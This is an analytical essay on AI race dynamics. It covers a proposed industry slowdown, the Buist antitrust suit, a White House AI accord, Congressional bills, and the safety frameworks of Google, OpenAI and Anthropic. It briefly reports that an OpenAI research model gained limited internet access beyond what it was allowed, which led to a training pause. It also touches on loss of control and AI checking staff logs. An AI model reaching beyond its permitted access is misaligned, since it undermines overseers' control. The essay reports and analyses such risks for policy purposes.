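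The companies differed publicly on whether such talks needed legal protection. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Lehane said much the same about cooperation between the three companies. The September reports quote no view from Google.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies later approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Law360's summary doesn't name the companies. Google may have been among them, since it was already in talks with two companies that probably were, but this is only a plausible guess.

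If Google did ask for the exemption and explained why competition was the problem, that would be its clearest known step towards addressing race dynamics. But the request could also increase power concentration by letting a few leading companies decide how fast the technology develops. If Google stayed out, it may have been protecting its defence in the search case, which stresses how fiercely AI companies compete and would have been awkward to reconcile before the appeals court with an official request for permission to compete less.

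Hassabis endorsed pacing, and Google took part in safety talks with rivals, but neither fact shows that Alphabet or Google adopted pacing as company policy. The evidence also doesn't show that the company stayed silent, because it could have told officials things that it didn't tell reporters.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on 18 September. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

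Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Price fixing is the classic example, but companies also compete by making better products. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. An AI slowdown might protect the public, whereas the carmakers' alleged deal harmed it, but in both cases customers wait longer for a better product.

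The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work was the confirmation.

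They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one shows intent. The first claim is weak, because a company that asks for permission may well be waiting for it before acting. The second is stronger, but only if OpenAI went ahead with a slowdown and not some less sensitive kind of safety work.

The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. Rivals who separately reach the same decision don't violate Section 1, even if each hopes the others will follow. Hassabis's post is particularly weak evidence of acceptance, because he said the details still needed working through. But courts can infer an agreement from public signals combined with private contact, and Lehane had confirmed the private contact.

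Google also can't rely on the difference between a personal post and a company position. An antitrust court would ask whether anyone with enough authority had committed Google to a deal with its competitors, and a senior executive can make that commitment without a formal policy.

To win damages, the plaintiffs must show that they lost something. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. Suppose an upgrade would be worth $5 a month to the average subscriber, and an agreement delays it by six weeks. Each subscriber would lose about $7.50, so 10 million subscribers would lose $75 million, or $225 million once a court triples the damages.

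The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to establish when the upgrade would otherwise have arrived. That is difficult because developers often miss their own deadlines, and some delays have nothing to do with rivals. To get an injunction, plaintiffs only need to show that an illegal agreement threatens to harm them.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements. His warning is hard to reconcile with the claim for damages, in which the plaintiffs treat faster AI as a benefit that customers were denied, but it makes sense as an objection to those companies setting the pace.

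Google had not responded to the Associated Press's request for comment by 19 September. The case was then a day old, and no court had ruled on whether the public statements constitute an agreement.

### Why safety is a poor defence

The companies' natural defence would be that slowing down makes AI safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price for design work, because it believed cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a company or profession can't defend restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so only Congress could make an exception.

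This is a serious problem for pacing, because the usual argument for it is that competition makes AI dangerous. The more clearly a company explains race dynamics to a judge, the closer it gets to the engineers' failed defence. The company has to argue instead that an agreement helps competition. For example, it might say that a common safety test lets customers compare models, which gives developers more reason to compete on safety.

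That argument works better for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Roughly, the agreements that would do most to slow a race are also the hardest to defend:

| What rivals might agree to do | Legal risk | Effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and dangerous model behaviour | Low | Small, since everyone can move as fast as before |
| Use the same safety tests | Fairly low, unless the tests shut out competitors | Moderate, if customers or governments insist on good results |
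| Hold back models until evaluators approve them | Higher | Larger |
| Limit how fast they improve their models | Highest | Largest |

Companies can still make the same argument to Congress. US law generally protects companies that ask the government for a rule, even if they ask together and the rule would reduce competition. Google could therefore, with little antitrust risk, support a law limiting how fast every developer can advance AI. Fear of lawsuits is a good reason for Google to avoid a private pact, but not for it to stay vague about what the law should be.

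### Exemption, guidance or neither?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the competition agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026).

One expert thought courts could handle legitimate cooperation under the "rule of reason", by weighing an agreement's actual effects on competition instead of condemning it automatically. The same expert warned against a general exemption because of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another accepted that companies might avoid useful cooperation without an exemption, but didn't want to clutter the law with special cases. A third preferred regulating AI in advance, because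 developers have shown they won't make it safe on their own.

One respondent objected to agencies or courts trading competition off against safety at all. *Professional Engineers* arguably rules that out, and a judge who accepted safety as a justification might have to accept other social goals too. The respondent preferred guidance to a law because agencies can withdraw guidance when the technology changes. Only a minority favoured requiring an exemption or guidance before any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

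"No exemption is needed" means that companies can probably go ahead with shared tests, but for a speed limit it may just mean that the pact would be illegal and should stay that way. Someone who thinks a speed limit is necessary would therefore not be very reassured to hear that existing law can deal with it.

A company can already describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal competition agency, can issue advisory opinions. Neither a letter nor an opinion would bind private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*, but both would be useful because companies would have to write down exactly what they meant to do, and the agencies could set limits.

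Companies can also work through a standards body, like the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. A 2004 federal law limits damages against standards organisations that notify the government of their work, but not against the companies taking part. Evan Miller, of the law firm Vinson & Elkins, reviews such options in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* and concludes that developers have more room to cooperate on safety than the argument over a waiver suggests. That seems right for the first two rows of the table, but much less certain for the last.

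Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the effort to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Bloomberg's source said it had already been added to the bill. As described, the exemption wouldn't legalise a pact to slow down, and a company could support it without taking any view on pacing.

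### Is it a moat?

The Trump administration accused the leading companies of "moat-digging", meaning that they want the exemption to protect themselves from competitors. It isn't obvious how a simple slowdown would do that, because if four leaders agree to improve their models more slowly, everyone outside the agreement gets a chance to catch up.

The charge makes more sense if the pact also raises costs for outsiders. Suppose the four leaders agree that a model is safe only after a $50 million audit, and large customters then refuse to buy anything without one. The leaders could afford the audit, but a start-up might not be able to. A pact could also keep the leaders in their current order, because whoever is ahead stays ahead if everyone slows down equally. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but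 points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

Google's interest is less clear, because its competitive position was changing fast. A freeze in September would have locked in that position before Google released the first Gemini 4 model, so a freeze in November would have suited it better. Any company with a better model on the way has a commercial reason to delay a pact, even if it sincerely wants one.

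Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But the two requests are compatible. If Congress limited the pace of AI development for everyone, the companies wouldn't need their own agreement, so an exemption is mainly useful until Congress acts. Ferguson would have a better case if the companies lobbied against strict rules once they had their exemption.

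Critics on the other side of politics were just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, a magazine that often criticises monopolies. They still want AI safety talks to go ahead, and propose a structure for the talks until Washington has better leadership. Even these critics accept that rivals may need to talk, but they disagree with the companies about what protection the talks deserve and who should control them.

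An exemption would also leave the incentive to cheat in place. The two firms in the example could make their promise openly and hire evaluators, but each would still do better by breaking it (81 rather than 49.5). To make the promise reliable, Congress would have to attach conditions, such as public reporting and a penalty for breaking the agreement. An exemption with enough conditions would resemble regulation, and it would probably do the most good in that form.

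### What Pichai signed

On 29 September, Pichai joined other technology executives at the White House and signed an accord on advanced AI. It commits the companies to internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). Because Pichai signed as Google's chief executive, the accord is better evidence of company policy than Hassabis's post.

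*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks earlier, President Trump had called fears about AI "a hoax" and attacked the push to slow it down. The accord is not an agreement to slow down, so a company could sign it without accepting anything Amodei had written about pace.

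The accord partly overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. If Google gave outside evaluators real access, its rivals could more easily trust any later promise about speed. Audits could therefore help make pacing possible, even though the president who hosted the signing opposed pacing.

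Because several rivals signed, each has a little less reason to fear that audits will put it at a disadvantage. But the accord is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Until then, a company that falls behind can cut its audits short and lose only some goodwill. By signing, Google made a useful commitment about its own conduct, but it didn't ask the government to change other companies' incentives, so signing counts as silence on race dynamics under the test for policy positions.

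### Words and releases

Google did not visibly slow down that autumn. It launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The testing company Artificial Analysis (November 2026) described the last of them in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. The launches also brought gains in capability. An earlier model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on 28 October, nine points above its predecessor, although Google had opened it only to selected users.

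| Company | What its executive said on 12 September | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI companies must slow down | Released new models in November, then delayed training the next one |
| OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | Paused training for 11 days, then released new models in November |
| Google | "the direction is correct" | Released four models in just over five weeks |

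OpenAI deserves credit for pausing, but neither of its pauses shows that it had joined a common slowdown, so the contrast with Google is less sharp than it first looks. The first pause, in August, came before Amodei had published anything about pacing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This was a response to its own safety failure.

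Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, in order to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI.

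This was a large sacrifice by the industry's standards, and it may have achieved very little directly. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller experiments continue during the delay, and rivals don't wait. The estimate fits the two-firm example, in which one firm's caution lowered the risk of disaster only from 10% to 9.1%.

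Amodei would say that the example leaves out imitation. He argues in the second essay that a company can start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful practice is possible, and that job candidates and customers will then press its competitors to copy it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. That may work for practices that are easy to copy. A six-week delay is a large sacrifice, and a competitor might prefer to use the time to get ahead.

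Release dates are also an imperfect measure of pacing. Developers finish most of the work on a model well before they launch it, so Google probably began the Gemini 4 models long before September. The company may also have held back something more capable. Better evidence would be when it starts training its next major model and whether outside evaluators can observe the training.

Still, the releases make it hard to argue that Hassabis's post changed what Google did in the following two months. They also make the case harder for the *Buist* plaintiffs, who have to show that Google's customers got improvements later than they otherwise would have. Google could have moved even faster without an agreement, but the plaintiffs might have trouble convincing a jury of that.

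Google and Amodei differ more over AI's role in improving AI. Amodei wants speed limits to stop AI from taking over the whole process of building its successors. Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's gains. He was describing partial automation, which Amodei's proposed limit might well allow. But Amodei gave this same trend as his first reason for slowing down, while Google presented it as a success.

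### The bills in Congress

By November, Amodei wanted a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing the most capable models. OpenAI had been less demanding. In September, Lehane said it favoured a federal framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and was open to a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. On the bills in general, he said OpenAI would support "Whatever we can get through".

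By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what Amodei asked for. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

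A limit of this kind would address race dynamics more directly than anything in the accord or the narrow antitrust exemption. It would apply to every large developer, so a careful company wouldn't have to trust its rivals or make a risky agreement with them. Officials would need a way to measure capability growth, which is difficult because a model can improve a lot at programming while barely changing at biology. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, but in September Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

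Google's official view of that limit is unclear. Its June white paper expresses concern about speed to market, which suggests that Google would be wary of a speed limit, but its position could have changed within five months. Hassabis's July proposal would be easier to reconcile with the draft than the white paper would.

If Google supported the limit in testimony or in a letter to the draft's sponsors, it would be backing roughly what Hassabis called the right direction. Google might have good reasons to oppose the limit, such as a poor definition of capability or the risk of falling behind China, but it would then be working against a measure to ease the race. Either position would show more about Alphabet's policy than the post did, because Congress could act on it.

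## Should an AI developer leave structural risks to governments?

Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their plan partly because solutions often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone. This suggests that developers should make their own models safe and governments should handle the harms that no single developer can prevent.

### The case for dividing the work

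The argument for leaving structural risks to governments is that responsibility should follow the power to act. A developer can decide how long to test a model and who may use it, but it can't set unemployment benefits, inspect its rivals or sign a treaty. On this view, problems that need new laws belong to governments. Amodei makes a related point in his second essay on pacing, where he writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the people who build it and on "the societies that govern it".

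A company that tried to redesign society would also lack legitimacy, because voters can't remove a chief executive the way they can remove a government that tolerates too much inequality. After Amodei's first essay, Karpf asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and wanted people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) raises the same question. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI laboratories would agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits might be wise, but a few companies would be choosing them for everyone.

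Competition law also restricts what rivals may agree to do, which is why Google and three other companies are now defendants in *Buist*. Amodei has asked for an American exemption, but it would help only in America. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has no authority companies could ask for one. Companies that sell their models in both places could therefore still face legal risk in Europe.

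Governments, by contrast, can bind every developer in their territory. In the two-firm race, a law that made both firms careful would reduce the risk of disaster far more than one firm's caution would. It would also raise each firm's expected payoff, so even selfish firms should want it.

These premises are largely true and are good reasons for governments to make and enforce the rules, but they don't show that a developer's duties end with its own models. A factory owner has no authority to set a city's pollution limits, but can still measure the factory's smoke, report the results to the city and support a limit for everyone.

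### Why a developer can't simply hand the problem over

A large developer's conduct is part of the structure in which its rivals operate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards. Google's safety rules also let it take competitors' safeguards into account. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, told Fortune (2025) in response to OpenAI's framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

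To relax its safeguards, OpenAI has to confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but might not stop it. Suppose four developers all have safeguards that score 9 out of 10, and one drops to 4. If the other three applied OpenAI's rule and judged the extra risk to be small, they could all drop to 5 and still be more protective than the first, but the average would have fallen from 9 to 4.75.

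Developers also help shape the institutions they defer to. In July 2025 Google agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary rules that help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google thanked the EU for the chance to comment on the code and wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the original. Such comments are proper, and regulators ask for them because companies know their products well. But a company that influences a rule through lobbying, or through litigation as in Google's search appeal, shares some responsibility for the result.

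Governments also lack information that developers have. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. Before requiring similar monitoring everywhere, a regulator would need to know that figure and whether the monitoring works. Developers also know before anyone else how long they test their models and how much of their research is done by AI.

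Finally, leaving structural risks to governments works only if governments take them on. Shah and colleagues leave approaches to these risks "for future work" without saying who should do it. If a developer assumes that governments are handling a problem they haven't noticed, the problem can grow while each does what it thinks is its job.

### A developer whose rivals cut their safety tests

Suppose a developer tests every new model for eight weeks, and several job applicants mention that two of its rivals have cut their testing from eight weeks to two.

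The developer has no right to inspect its rivals, and a private agreement with them on a minimum testing period could bring a lawsuit. These are sound reasons for it to keep testing its own models and leave the rivals to regulators. But regulators may not know that the rivals have cut their testing, and the developer does. If it says nothing, loses customers for a year and then shortens its own tests to two weeks, it gives the next company a reason to do the same.

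The two-firm race gives a rough idea of what a developer could achieve by supporting regulation. If only one firm is careful, it lowers the risk of disaster by 0.9 percentage points and gives up most of its expected payoff. A law that made both firms careful would lower the risk by 9 points. If a firm's support made such a law 10 percentage points more likely, that support would also lower the expected risk by 0.9 points, at little more than the cost of lobbying. A firm that tests carefully but makes the law 10 points less likely cancels roughly all of the risk reduction from its testing.

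Nobody knows how much one company's support influences a legislature, and a 10-point effect would be large for most bills. Still, what a developer asks governments to do may matter as much as how it tests its models.

In this case the developer should publish the length of its own tests and ask for a minimum standard that applies to everyone. It should also pass the applicants' claims to the regulator, in confidence and marked as unverified, because publicly accusing a competitor over gossip could be unfair. The regulator can then check the claims, and the legislature can use the developer's information when it decides what the minimum should be.

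### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle the same risks

Like Google, OpenAI builds its safety rules around the dangerous capabilities of its own models. Its 2025 framework lists three kinds that it tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

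Mass unemployment could easily cost that much. But it would probably build up over years, and governments could respond with taxes and benefits, so it would likely fail OpenAI's last criterion. Shah and colleagues exclude slow harms for a similar reason. A permanent loss of human influence could meet that criterion because it would be impossible to remedy. It might still fail others, because it is hard to measure and wouldn't necessarily kill anyone or reduce economic output.

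OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in that framework, partly because it believed that many of the problems need solutions at "a systemic or societal level". Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about structural risks. But OpenAI also described its part in those solutions, which included helping to run the C2PA standard and supporting bills in Florida and California on recording where AI content comes from.

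OpenAI promises to halt further development at its highest danger level for self-improving AI until it has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of that level is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The fixed baseline year makes this easier to check than Google's comparison with unspecified "historical rates". The promise covers only OpenAI's own models, and the details may change, since Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

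Anthropic discusses racing most directly. GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

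The argument is sound but limited, and it matches what happens to a lone careful firm in the two-firm race. But any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use it to justify continuing development. Anthropic limits this danger with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads in highly capable models, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If there is strong evidence that all its competitors can make such a case, it will also delay if necessary to match their protections.

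The second commitment doesn't apply if even one rival is secretive. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of providing strong evidence, there would be a 41% chance that all four did. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and it later delayed training a model even though its rivals hadn't agreed to do the same.

The most useful part of the policy may be a reporting rule. The rule applies if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because rivals' models would be dangerous anyway. Anthropic must then publish how it compares with those rivals, how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. It may redact sensitive details, but outsiders can still check whether a company that blames a collective problem has tried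 to solve it.

Anthropic also covers part of the gap that Google DeepMind's four risk areas leave around power concentration. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers make a strong case that no insider, including the chief executive, could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI check the logs for worrying behaviour by staff. The recommendation wouldn't prevent a company from becoming too powerful through ordinary success.

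OpenAI argues instead that competition helps prevent power concentration. It can, but it also gives companies a reason to rush, so OpenAI's proposed limits would need to slow its rivals without driving them out of the market.

| | Racing | Job loss | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Safety rules consider rivals' safeguards | Policy paper supports training and, if needed, stronger unemployment insurance | No critical capability level |
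| OpenAI | Conditions on matching weaker rivals; proposes shared limits | Not a tracked category | Not a tracked category; relies partly on competition |
| Anthropic | Some commitments depend on rivals; must report its advocacy in some cases | Outside the safety policy's thresholds; Amodei lists economic disruption as a serious risk | Recommends controls on insiders, including the chief executive |

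The table compares safety rules and a few public statements, so it doesn't fully cover each company's work on jobs. Anthropic, for example, limits its safety policy to catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Amodei also refers to the company's work on economic scenarios.

Google's narrow safety rules are fairly typical. Its researchers were unusually open about the limits of their approach, because they named structural risks as a category and acknowledged leaving them out. But Anthropic has gone further by committing to report on its advocacy when competition influences a decision.

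### "Systemic" and "structural" in EU law

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risks" from general-purpose AI models, a different concept from structural risks. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on a model. This legal test concerns how capable the model is and how far the harm reaches. Whether a risk is structural depends on how the harm comes about, particularly whether one actor could have prevented it.

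| Example | Systemic in EU law? | Structural? |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a leading model to design a virus | Yes | No |
| Leading developers all shorten their safety tests | Not by itself | Yes |
| Many simple pricing programs learn to keep prices high | No | Yes |
| Millions of agents built on leading models cause a financial crash | Probably | Yes |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that include concentration of power and risks to economic security and democratic processes. A company could consider concentration of power and conclude that its model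 poses no such systemic risk.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit neatly into the code's definition of loss of control, which is people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. People could gradually lose influence while every model still obeyed somebody. Races fit the code even less well, because signatories assess risks that stem from a model, and a race stems from how companies respond to one another. The code does ask developers to consider how a model interacts with other AI systems, including whether they might collude or come into conflict, which covers part of what Tomašev and colleagues feared about networks of agents.

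The EU could still ease a race without naming it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's drafters described it as a voluntary way to comply with obligations that apply to providers of the most advanced models. A company that refuses to sign still has to meet them. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their full safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them, which gives the regulator information it would otherwise lack.

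The code is also stricter about comparing models than the companies' own rules are. A developer may compare a new model with an older "safe reference model" only if there are no reasonable grounds to consider the older model's risks unacceptable, so a careless rival's product wouldn't qualify.

### What Google said when it signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 30 July 2025 that Google would sign the GPAI Code of Practice, and that Meta was so far the only American technology giant to refuse. The European Commission had promised signatories "streamlined compliance" with obligations that would apply from 2 August (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

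In its statement, Google said it hoped the code would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools. It wrote that AI could boost Europe's economy by 8%, or €1.4 trillion, a year by 2034, and that "Prompt and widespread deployment is important." It remained concerned that the AI Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, specifically through departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

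Google doesn't mention races, power concentration or people losing influence in the statement. By signing, it accepted rules for itself without asking the EU to change rivals' incentives, so the signature expressed no position on structural risk. Google's complaint about slower approvals is harder to judge because it didn't identify the steps it meant. Cutting time for safety tests could make a race worse, although removing a duplicate form would do no harm. Google also promised to be an active voice for a "pro-innovation approach", so it expected to keep influencing how the EU applies the code.

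### American states and the international report

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) focuses on sudden disasters. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with that law and the EU code. The framework covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It currently addresses the same four categories of risk as the EU code.

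The law's "single incident" wording excludes some structural harms. If AI systems at thousands of firms together cost 100,000 people $20,000 a year each, the annual loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would have caused it. The law is more relevant to races between developers, because it applies to rivals too and covers the kind of disaster a rushed model could cause.

Other states are adding similar rules. From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Audits should make it harder for a developer to cut its tests quietly, although their value depends on what the auditors check.

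The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "systemic risks" more broadly than EU law does, in a sense closer to Shah and colleagues' list. But the report reviews evidence for policymakers and isn't binding on developers or governments.

Coverage is therefore uneven. Laws that set common duties for developers may ease races, and governments already have labour and tax policies for unemployment, however well those work. Gradual disempowerment is the most neglected risk. It isn't among OpenAI's tracked categories or the four risks that every EU signatory must assess, and it wouldn't come from a single incident. The worry about leaving a problem to someone else seems justified for this risk.

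### What a developer can reasonably do

A developer should disclose what it knows about structural risks, especially when competition has affected its decisions. It could publish how long it tested each model, explain any large cut in testing time and state whether a rival's release was one of the reasons. It could give a regulator, in confidence, the details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. A developer gives up far less by disclosing this information than by pausing development while rivals continue, and disclosure gives governments evidence they can use.

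It should also support specific rules that bind both itself and its competitors. Google has written that its safeguards protect society only if others adopt them, so it already accepts the main argument for such rules. Legislatures vote on particular bills, so general praise for regulation isn't enough. A developer should say which requirements it wants, who should enforce them and what should happen to a developer that ignores them.

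Finally, a developer shouldn't oppose measures that it says are needed. It can still object to a badly written bill, but it should identify the faulty clause and propose a replacement that would bind the same companies at least as firmly. If a trade association it funds lobbies against such a measure, the developer should disagree in public, because otherwise it can take credit for supporting regulation while paying someone else to fight it.

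These duties don't require a developer to design a tax system, decide how much influence people should have over an automated economy, or stop all development while its rivals continue. But the developer is still responsible for its own models if governments fail to act. Competition may be a reason to drop a precaution that achieves nothing unless everyone adopts it, but it is not a good reason to release a model that the developer believes could cause severe harm.
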